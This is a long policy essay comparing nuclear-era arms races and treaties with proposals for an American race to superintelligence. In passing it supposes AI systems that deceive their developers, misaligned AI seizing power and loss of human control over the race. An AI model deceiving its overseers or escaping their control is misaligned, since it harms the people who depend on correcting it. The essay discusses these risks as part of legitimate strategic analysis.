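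Truman then had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed asking other countries to join in renouncing it. Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviets would build it anyway. Truman agreed, and on 31 January 1950 he ordered the work to continue.

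The United States tested a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that drew part of its power from fusion in August 1953, and one of the modern type in November 1955. The United States could perhaps have waited a year or two to see how the Soviet Union would respond, since it had hundreds of fission bombs in reserve. But this time the rival was real, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

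*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues against decisive leads on the grounds that the bomb brought the United States great influence, but the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than ever before. That influence is hard to measure. The monopoly reassured Western Europe while the United States brought most of its army home, and it may have deterred an invasion, although there is no good evidence that Stalin was planning one. It did not secure international control of the bomb, prevent the Berlin blockade or stop the Soviet programme, which it probably made more urgent.

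### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither Report, by a committee of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the air force. By Ellsberg's account, in 1958 the air force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps as early as 1959. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would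 live to collect.

The estimates relied largely on what Soviet factories could produce if they tried. The US Army and Navy gave lower estimates, but these had little influence. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap in 1961, when American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet force from 50 to 100 launchers in June to 10 to 25 in September. Ellsberg remembered a count of four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. Later evidence supports a figure close to four.

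The discovery did not stop the American build-up. By 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs on land and 656 missiles on submarines. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said the country would not have built such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning. The Soviet Union began its own large build-up in the 1960s and had more ICBMs than the United States by the early 1970s, when the two governments agreed to limit them.

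Belfield suggests that the way the United States revealed its superiority made things worse. In October 1961 an American official said in a speech that there was no missile gap, which humiliated Khrushchev during a party congress. Belfield describes the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of the response, but Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech. A link with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is more plausible, because putting medium-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way for Khrushchev to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

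### Belfield's warning and the case for the scientists

Belfield argues that in both episodes talented and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy for survival, but mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought the atomic bomb forward by about ten years, and the missile gap may have brought large ICBM forces forward by about five. Without wartime spending and fear, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control could have had a better chance. He worries that AI researchers could make the same mistake by supporting an all-out national project to beat a Chinese one that does not exist.

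These estimates of lost time are speculative. British scientists had concluded independently that a bomb was possible, and several governments would have become interested after the war. The American government had also given its first ICBM top priority in 1955, before Sputnik, so the mistaken belief in a missile gap explains the size of the American missile force better than the decision to build one.

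Belfield also repeats Ellsberg's inference that the Soviet Union could not have been planning world conquest because it had only four ICBMs. This inference is too strong. The first Soviet ICBM was large, expensive and slow to prepare, so Khrushchev had practical reasons to wait for a better model. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was deploying hundreds of shorter-range missiles that could hit Western Europe.

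The main reply to Belfield is that the scientists of 1942 made the right decision given what they knew. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, objects that scepticism is not obviously the right response to uncertainty about an enemy. Even a small chance that a murderous regime would have the only atomic bombs could justify a very large project. An American monopoly was also much less dangerous than a German one would have been. Hitler had already started a world war without atomic bombs, while Truman, who used them to destroy two cities, afterwards refused to start another war with them.

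Belfield largely accepts this. He calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), a shorter version of the argument, says they were surely right to sprint in 1942. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Fear of Germany was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project but a poor one to continue it after November 1944. Those who wanted to continue needed to justify the bomb by its use against Japan or its value against the Soviet Union. Officials in McNamara's position in any future race would face the same problem, because once a programme has money, staff and political support, learning that the rival is far behind may not be enough to slow it down.

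The two episodes also cannot show that governments usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield gives another example of overestimation from the mid-1950s, when the United States built more than 2,500 bombers partly because it expected a large Soviet fleet, but the Soviet Union made only 93 of the bombers that had caused the alarm. However, the Americans underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, and they were right to expect a Soviet hydrogen bomb. When a reader raised such counterexamples, Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to establish which mistake is more common.

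His most useful advice is to find out whether there is a race before joining it. In some of the race models, information can make close rivals more reckless. But in 1942 and 1961 the rivals were far apart, and accurate information would have given the United States less reason to hurry. Secrecy made that information harder to get. Groves reportedly tried to keep the news about Germany from his scientists, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret.

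Progress in AI may be harder to verify than missile deployments because it is less visible. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev faked progress in missiles, and the United States responded by building a force that soon outnumbered his many times over.

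## Three arms treaties: competition under agreed limits

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether to ban atomic bombs before or after setting up inspections. Rivals have sometimes agreed on more modest limits and kept competing within them. Five naval powers stopped a battleship race in 1922, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles and the defences against them. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year banned a whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

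### Battleships: the Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which people then measured a navy's strength. None could easily afford them. Japan spent about a third of its government budget on its navy in 1921, and Weapons and Warfare calls the race financially unsustainable for the United States. When a conference opened in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, many of them unfinished, if the others made similar cuts.

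The treaty of 6 February 1922 gave each navy a list of ships it could keep and a tonnage limit (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| Country | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling for capital ships (tons) | Ceiling for aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
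| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio between the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The navies had to sink or break up most of their surplus ships within 18 months. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total to be scrapped at more than 1.6 million tons.

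A ship weighs much more with full fuel tanks, so the negotiators had to define its weight. They chose "standard displacement", which includes the crew, guns and ammunition but leaves out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. Governments had to tell each other when they began a replacement ship, how large it was and when they finished it. The treaty had no provision for inspections. This hardly mattered for battleships, because each took years to build in a large shipyard, but cheating on cruisers was easier. Some Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their limit of 10,000 tons. British dockyard workers discovered that one of the Italian ships was overweight when it put into Gibraltar for repairs in the 1930s.

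Japan's naval staff had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted 60 percent because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have lacked strong bases nearby, which made the ratio less dangerous to Japan than it looked.

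Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited their size and guns but not their number, and the navies were soon building many at or near the maximum of 10,000 tons. Their number was left unlimited partly to secure an agreement. France had demanded 350,000 tons of capital ships, and *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that concessions on cruisers and submarines helped persuade it to accept half that amount. The treaty also let each navy convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two that it would otherwise have had to scrap, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

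The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers. Many Japanese officers resented being held to a lower ratio again, and their influence grew. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. The limits ended for everyone on 31 December 1936.

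Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had thought the ratio worked well for Japan. *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes him calling the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties", since Japan could not win a building race against American industry. He was right. Japan built two battleships of more than 60,000 tons each, but in 1940 a single American law authorised expanding the US fleet by about 70 percent.

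### Missiles and missile defences: the agreements of 1972

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which shoots down incoming warheads, threatened this balance. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and one side also has 200 interceptors that never miss. If the enemy fires everything, 800 warheads get through. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys 850 missiles on the ground, it can stop the remaining 150. An ABM system could therefore protect a country that struck first, even though it would do little for a country that was attacked first. The other side would have to build more missiles or be ready to fire the ones it had before they were destroyed.

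The ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors each, one around the capital and one around a missile field. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. According to the official American account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each side would leave the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. The treaty also restricted radars, because a government could make interceptors fairly quickly but needed years to build the largest radars. New early-warning radars had to be near the border and face outward, which made them of little use for defending the interior.

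Of all the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came closest to a mutual promise not to seek a decisive lead. Each government could check that the other was not building the nationwide missile defence it would need to start a nuclear war and survive, even though it could not check the other's intentions.

The Interim Agreement, signed on the same day, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including those under construction. The United States could have up to 710 submarine launch tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each had to retire older launchers to reach its maximum. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the agreement's text and an official commentary.

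The American government accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union because it had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and a lead in missiles with several warheads. It also did not plan to build many more launchers, while the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly. Congress still disliked the unequal totals and asked for equal limits in any later treaty. Timing mattered more to the Soviet Union. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that Soviet leaders did not feel ready to discuss limits until they had caught up.

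The agreements limited the number of launchers because satellites could photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside it. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its launchers deliberately. A joint commission dealt with suspected violations. According to the official account of the ABM Treaty, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation, but this proved too favourable. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

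### The gap left for multiple warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads that can each hit a different target. The Interim Agreement counted such a missile's launcher once, however many warheads the missile carried. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet records to show that the Soviet Union kept about 1,400 land-based launchers from 1976 to 1979, not counting some older ones. But by 1979 it had almost 500 missiles with multiple warheads, which carried more than 3,000 warheads in total. The American land-based force had about 2,200 warheads.

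MIRVs also undermined the purpose of the ABM Treaty. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for each missile it destroys. A missile with ten warheads could destroy five silos, even with two warheads aimed at each. The two governments had protected their ability to retaliate by limiting defences, then put it at risk again by making a first strike more effective. Submarines limited the danger because they were much harder to find than silos.

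Michael Krepon thinks that hard-liners in both capitals wanted MIRVs and arranged the talks to avoid a ban (*Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, Arms Control Wonk, 2016). The American proposal required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. The Soviet proposal allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Krepon argues that inspection was not the main obstacle, because the United States could have monitored a ban on flight tests without sending anyone to the Soviet Union, and neither side was likely to rely on a system it had not tested.

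MIRVs appealed to the Nixon administration because they were cheap. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, later wrote that they added warheads without a costly expansion of the missile force, when many members of Congress opposed defence spending. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought more carefully about "a MIRVed world", though Krepon does not believe the consequences had surprised Kissinger.

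The uncounted improvements also led the Americans to overestimate their rival again. Podvig notes that American intelligence agencies knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had but not how accurate they were. The agencies estimated that half the warheads from the newest models would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, while Soviet test data gave 350 to 400 metres. Analysts therefore thought the Soviet Union could destroy most American silos by the early 1980s, but it barely reached that ability in 1991. This supposed "window of vulnerability" helped justify a new generation of American missiles.

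The agreement does not deserve all the blame for this. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs in 1970, two years before it signed. Kissinger pointed out in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that the Soviet Union later exceeded 1,000 MIRVed missiles, a ceiling that American officials had considered intolerably high in 1974. The freeze did stop both sides from adding launchers, and without it they might have added both launchers and warheads.

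### How the missile limits ended

The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both governments continued to observe it while they negotiated. Later treaties, beginning with one on medium-range missiles in 1987, required reductions and allowed on-site inspections.

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, as the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. Bush wanted a missile defence against countries such as North Korea and no longer regarded Russia as an enemy. The day after the withdrawal, Russia announced that it would not be bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Russia later developed weapons that it said could evade American defences.

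New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) cites that war as an example of how outside events can break an agreement between two countries.

### The ban on biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. Nixon ended the offensive programme on 25 November 1969, and the military destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that the Soviet Union opposed a British proposal for a ban but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

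The convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether work is legal depends on its purpose. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and can regrow a large stock from a small sample, so countries could not check compliance by counting, as they could with missile silos. The convention also provided no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

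Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the Soviet government did the opposite of the American one at about the same time, setting up a large programme to exploit new biotechnology, including genetic engineering. Much of the work was done in officially civilian institutes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, puts the number of people involved at 65,000. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but lacked proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

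The lack of inspections may also have led Soviet officials to misjudge what the United States was doing. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports on a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who believe that officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. Inspections of the former American plants might have corrected that mistake, though the programme also had other motives.

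It proved very difficult to add inspections later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons: companies as well as governments do the relevant work, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of it has peaceful uses. In 2001, after six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would not catch violators and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The convention remains in force and has more than 180 members, but it still has no inspectorate.

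### What made limits hold

The limits that held applied to large objects that took years to build. Governments kept to the ceilings on battleships and missile launchers without inspectors, because outsiders could count the ships and silos. Inspectors did help in later agreements, and *Governing dual-use technologies* credits them with much of the success of the START treaties and the ban on chemical weapons.

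Each side also had to accept its share. The Soviet Union waited to negotiate until it was roughly equal, which suggests that a country with a large lead may find its rival unwilling to talk. Katō, however, signed although Japan was weaker, because he expected it to fall further behind without a treaty. A country can also come to reject a ratio it once accepted. By 1934 Japan had grown no weaker compared with the United States, but the officers who thought 60 percent humiliating had won the argument at home.

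A government can tolerate some cheating if it will have time to respond. A cruiser 1,000 tons over the limit did not change the balance at sea, and a few hidden missiles would have added little to a force of more than 2,000. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a clear violation, but a single radar could not defend the Soviet Union. The same tolerance made the biological convention weaker. The United States thought biological weapons had little military value and that its nuclear weapons could deter their use, so it was willing to sign without a way to detect violations. If a few months of secret AI work could give one side a decisive lead, neither side could safely be as tolerant of cheating.

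Saving money gave governments a reason to keep the limits even when they distrusted each other. The battleship treaty spared all five powers an expensive building programme. The military shut down the only American ABM site in 1976, within months of completing it, because Congress saw little value in it. But the wish to save money did not always lead to restraint. MIRVs were attractive because they were a cheap way to add warheads without exceeding a limit on launchers.

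These conditions are hard to separate from the state of relations between the rivals. The Washington conference also settled several disputes in the Pacific, and Japan left the naval treaty after invading Manchuria and quitting the League of Nations. Good relations may have produced the limits, rather than resulting from them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* argues that each affects the other, because seeking restraint can improve relations.

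### The case against relying on limits

Critics argue that limits constrain only the side that obeys them, because a democracy has trouble hiding a violation from its newspapers and legislators, while a closed state can sign an agreement and secretly violate it. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Such scepticism persists in a collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which includes an essay called "Why Arms Control Must Fail".

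A treaty may also encourage the side that complies to build less than the treaty allows. After the 1922 naval treaty, Congress did not pay for a navy as large as the treaty permitted, and it began to make up the difference only in 1934. Detecting a violation may not help much. The strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what a democracy would do once it had caught the other side cheating, given that rearming would be expensive and many voters would doubt the evidence. The United States protested about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years but did not leave the ABM Treaty.

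The biological convention strongly supports the critics, since the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for two decades and the United States had already destroyed its stocks. But the United States had given up these weapons for its own reasons and probably would not have kept them if the treaty had failed. The other two cases fit the argument less well. Japan stayed within its battleship ceiling until it had given notice and the treaty had expired. The Soviet Union added thousands of warheads after 1972, but the agreement allowed this and the United States had done it first. The United States, not the Soviet Union or Russia, withdrew from the ABM Treaty. In both cases, competition in weapons that the treaties did not limit weakened the treaties more than secret cheating did.

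## The case for an American lead in AI, and the case against it

Critics of arms control who expect an adversary to cheat can seek safety through superiority instead. Since 2024, several influential Americans have proposed this approach for AI. They want the United States, alone or with its allies, to build the most powerful systems before China does.

### The proposals

The best-known case for an American lead is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Aschenbrenner (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still build it first. He especially feared a dictatorship that could never fall. Past dictators needed soldiers, police and officials who might refuse to obey, but a ruler with superintelligence could use machines instead.

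Aschenbrenner did not believe any start-up could handle superintelligence, and he expected the American government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Its members would secure their own supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and develop AI quickly. Amodei wanted "robust military superiority" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*) and hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining. This plan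 might be less dangerous than a purely American monopoly if several governments had to agree on how to use the technology. Amodei has since called for slower development.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI and acquire it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The administration expected the winner to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, but this might require only an ordinary lead rather than a decisive one.

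American policy has not consistently aimed at a decisive lead either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first would be unlikely to let its rival buy advanced chips.

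### How a lead buys time

One argument for an American lead is that it would give developers time to work on safety. Suppose an American project is 12 months ahead of its Chinese rival when its engineers discover that their newest system deceives them. They stop increasing its capabilities for eight months while they fix the problem. If the rival continues at the same pace, the Americans will still be four months ahead when they resume.

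Suppose they overestimated their lead and were only six months ahead. The rival catches up six months into the pause and is two months ahead by the end. If it has ignored the same fault, the pause has let a less careful developer go first. The pause could also fail if the estimate was right but the rival sped up. If the rival copied the leader's ideas and moved one and a half times as fast, it would make 12 months of progress in eight.

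A cautious leader can therefore pause only for as long as it is sure its lead will last. If it thinks the gap is between 6 and 18 months, any pause longer than 6 months risks letting its rival catch up, even though the middle of the range is 12. A leader can also underestimate its lead, as the Americans did in the late 1950s when they imagined hundreds of Soviet missiles. If it wrongly believed its rival was only a month behind, it would skip a pause that it easily had time for.

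Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin for safety, but one or two months would not. If Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months, as Drexel reports, the existing lead may be too short to provide that margin. Aschenbrenner wanted to extend it, partly by greatly improving security at American laboratories.

Advocates of speed can also argue that safety research depends on progress in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this argument but reject it. Researchers may be able to learn how to control powerful AI only by studying it, and AI systems may soon do much of the research. The best plan might then be to advance quickly while AI is still fairly harmless, and use the whole lead for a long pause just before it becomes dangerous.

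Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to learn from each generation of systems. This argument is weaker if the developer really does stop, because the pause gives its researchers extra time with the most useful systems. Their better answer is that much safety research consists of tests meant to show when a developer should stop, which are of little use to a developer that cannot. After years of treating speed as a matter of national survival, a government might find it very hard to order a pause just when its AI was becoming most valuable.

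A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival, for instance with export controls on chips. This is better for safety than speeding up, because the leader gains time without bringing dangerous AI closer, but it could still increase the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

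### Whether a lead could be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the gap between two countries' AI systems may matter more than the level the leader has reached. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country whose best system was at level 15 but not one whose best system was at level 29. Advocates of a decisive lead often seem to imagine instead a particular level of AI that defeats everything below it.

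Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into military dominance. Some analysts worry that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. The attacker would need near-perfect success. China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, so an attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave six, enough to devastate several American cities. An American president would also have to trust a method that nobody had tried in war.

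Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that anyone can know the limits of a superintelligence, and they compare the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their warning against certainty is fair, but it gives a government no reason to plan on disarming a nuclear power. They also point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a country quicker to launch its weapons in a crisis.

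Turning an AI lead into military strength could also take longer than the lead lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, a country still needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and its factories and robots may improve much more slowly than its software. Cyber attacks would need fewer factories, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that even countries with strong cyber forces have rarely used them to do severe, well-targeted damage in wartime.

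Rivals can also catch up by copying. They can train their own models on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. They can also steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are required to run it. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies were at about level 2 or 3 in 2025. Only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

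Theft would not necessarily end a lead. The thief would have a copy of one model, while the leader might have more chips to run it on and a better version in development. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until four years after Fuchs gave it information from Los Alamos. But software is much easier to reproduce than a plutonium plant, so an AI lead that depended mainly on secret software could disappear very quickly.

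Finally, the leader's own progress may slow. If each improvement requires far more computing power and data than the last, the leader has to spend heavily to move ahead, while followers can learn from its work. This would keep leads small unless better algorithms, perhaps designed by AI, let the leader avoid the rising costs.

### The reply from an intelligence explosion

Advocates of a decisive lead can reply that these obstacles matter only while progress is slow. If an intelligence explosion turned a few months' lead into years of progress, rivals would gain little by copying the leader's older models, and the leader might invent weapons and factories that overcame the other obstacles too.

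But a leader that pauses to work on safety gives up some of its lead. Suppose an intelligence explosion takes 12 months and the leader begins 12 months before its rival. If the leader never pauses, it finishes as the rival starts. If it pauses for eight months, the rival is already eight months into its own explosion when the leader finishes. The leader might still win, but its much smaller lead would make it harder to dominate anyone. Aschenbrenner hoped that AI researchers working much faster than humans would do a great deal of safety work in a short pause, and they might, if the leader could trust them.

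Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country has a decisive lead only if it controls its AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes control less likely because people have little time to react. They are right to combine the two chances. If an explosion had a 60 percent chance of producing a big enough lead, and the leader then had a 70 percent chance of keeping control, it would have only a 42 percent chance of dominating its rivals. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't refute it, because an advocate may care more about preventing China from gaining such power than about gaining it.

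### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept two premises of the case for racing and work out what else follows from them: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Both premises are necessary to justify a race. If superintelligence were not decisive, the United States could accept coming second, and if China did not understand its importance, China would not be racing.

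If both premises hold, China would have to regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the technology, and the United States might then lose its lead. If American security prevented this, China would have more reason to attack. Strict security might also make an attack easier by concentrating the project in a few places. A Chinese government unwilling to start a nuclear war might still hope that a limited attack would set the Americans back without provoking one.

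Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. China might fail to see what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but its electricity use, chip purchases and recruitment of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it thought it could still win, but that would require a very close race. Neither side could then spare any time for safety, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to allow it to pause.

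The same premises imply that loss of control would be more dangerous and more likely. An AI that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too. Other countries could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage would probably require a sudden leap, which would leave the least time to develop ways to control the system.

Even a fully controlled system could endanger American democracy. The few people in charge of it, whether in a company, a government project or the security services, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the army that it gave the United States over China. They might use it well, but nobody could force them to. A race makes this problem harder to solve because the government would build the system quickly and in secret.

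The trap is hard to escape for anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but governments are unlikely to be certain. An American government that saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence being decisive might want insurance against a Chinese monopoly, while a Chinese government with the same doubts might not risk war to stop an American project. The choice between theft and attack also leaves out the possibility that theft partly succeeds. Spies might steal enough to shorten a 12-month lead to six months, which would still allow a pause of several months.

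In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that Amodei's plan is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A coalition of democracies would be no safer than a dictatorship if neither could control what it had built. Amodei would presumably answer that a lead gives democracies a better chance of learning to control AGI first.

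Rendall and colleagues question whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work even if the AI could be controlled. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime even when nobody could force it to accept one. They see little sign of such a desire in the Trump administration, which has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would do what people intended.

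They also object that the United States might lose the race. They believe China is not yet racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could persuade it to start, and the United States might then face a Chinese superintelligence earlier than it would have otherwise.

### What racing is worth to the country that races

Advocates often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this view and change the payoffs in two steps. The table shows what one of two identical countries gets, alongside the payoffs from *The Manhattan Trap*. The numbers only illustrate how the outcomes rank.

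| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | Risks of a race added | Decisive lead less likely | *The Manhattan Trap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. They describe five ways in which AI could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AI could seize power, or someone could misuse an obedient one. Fear of a rival's AI could lead to a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could bring down the institutions people rely on. Competition could also lead people to hand over more and more decisions to machines until they lost control. A technical solution to alignment would remove only the first danger. The others also need laws, agreements and changes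 in institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

The second step lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a country that wins may still not be able to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but on their numbers racing is still never worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races, and if the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country with even a slight doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore race.

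The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* do support restraint, because racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a similar result from their own list of dangers. A country that races alone can also lose control of its AI or provoke a war, but the payoff for racing alone in their table isn't reduced to account for these dangers.

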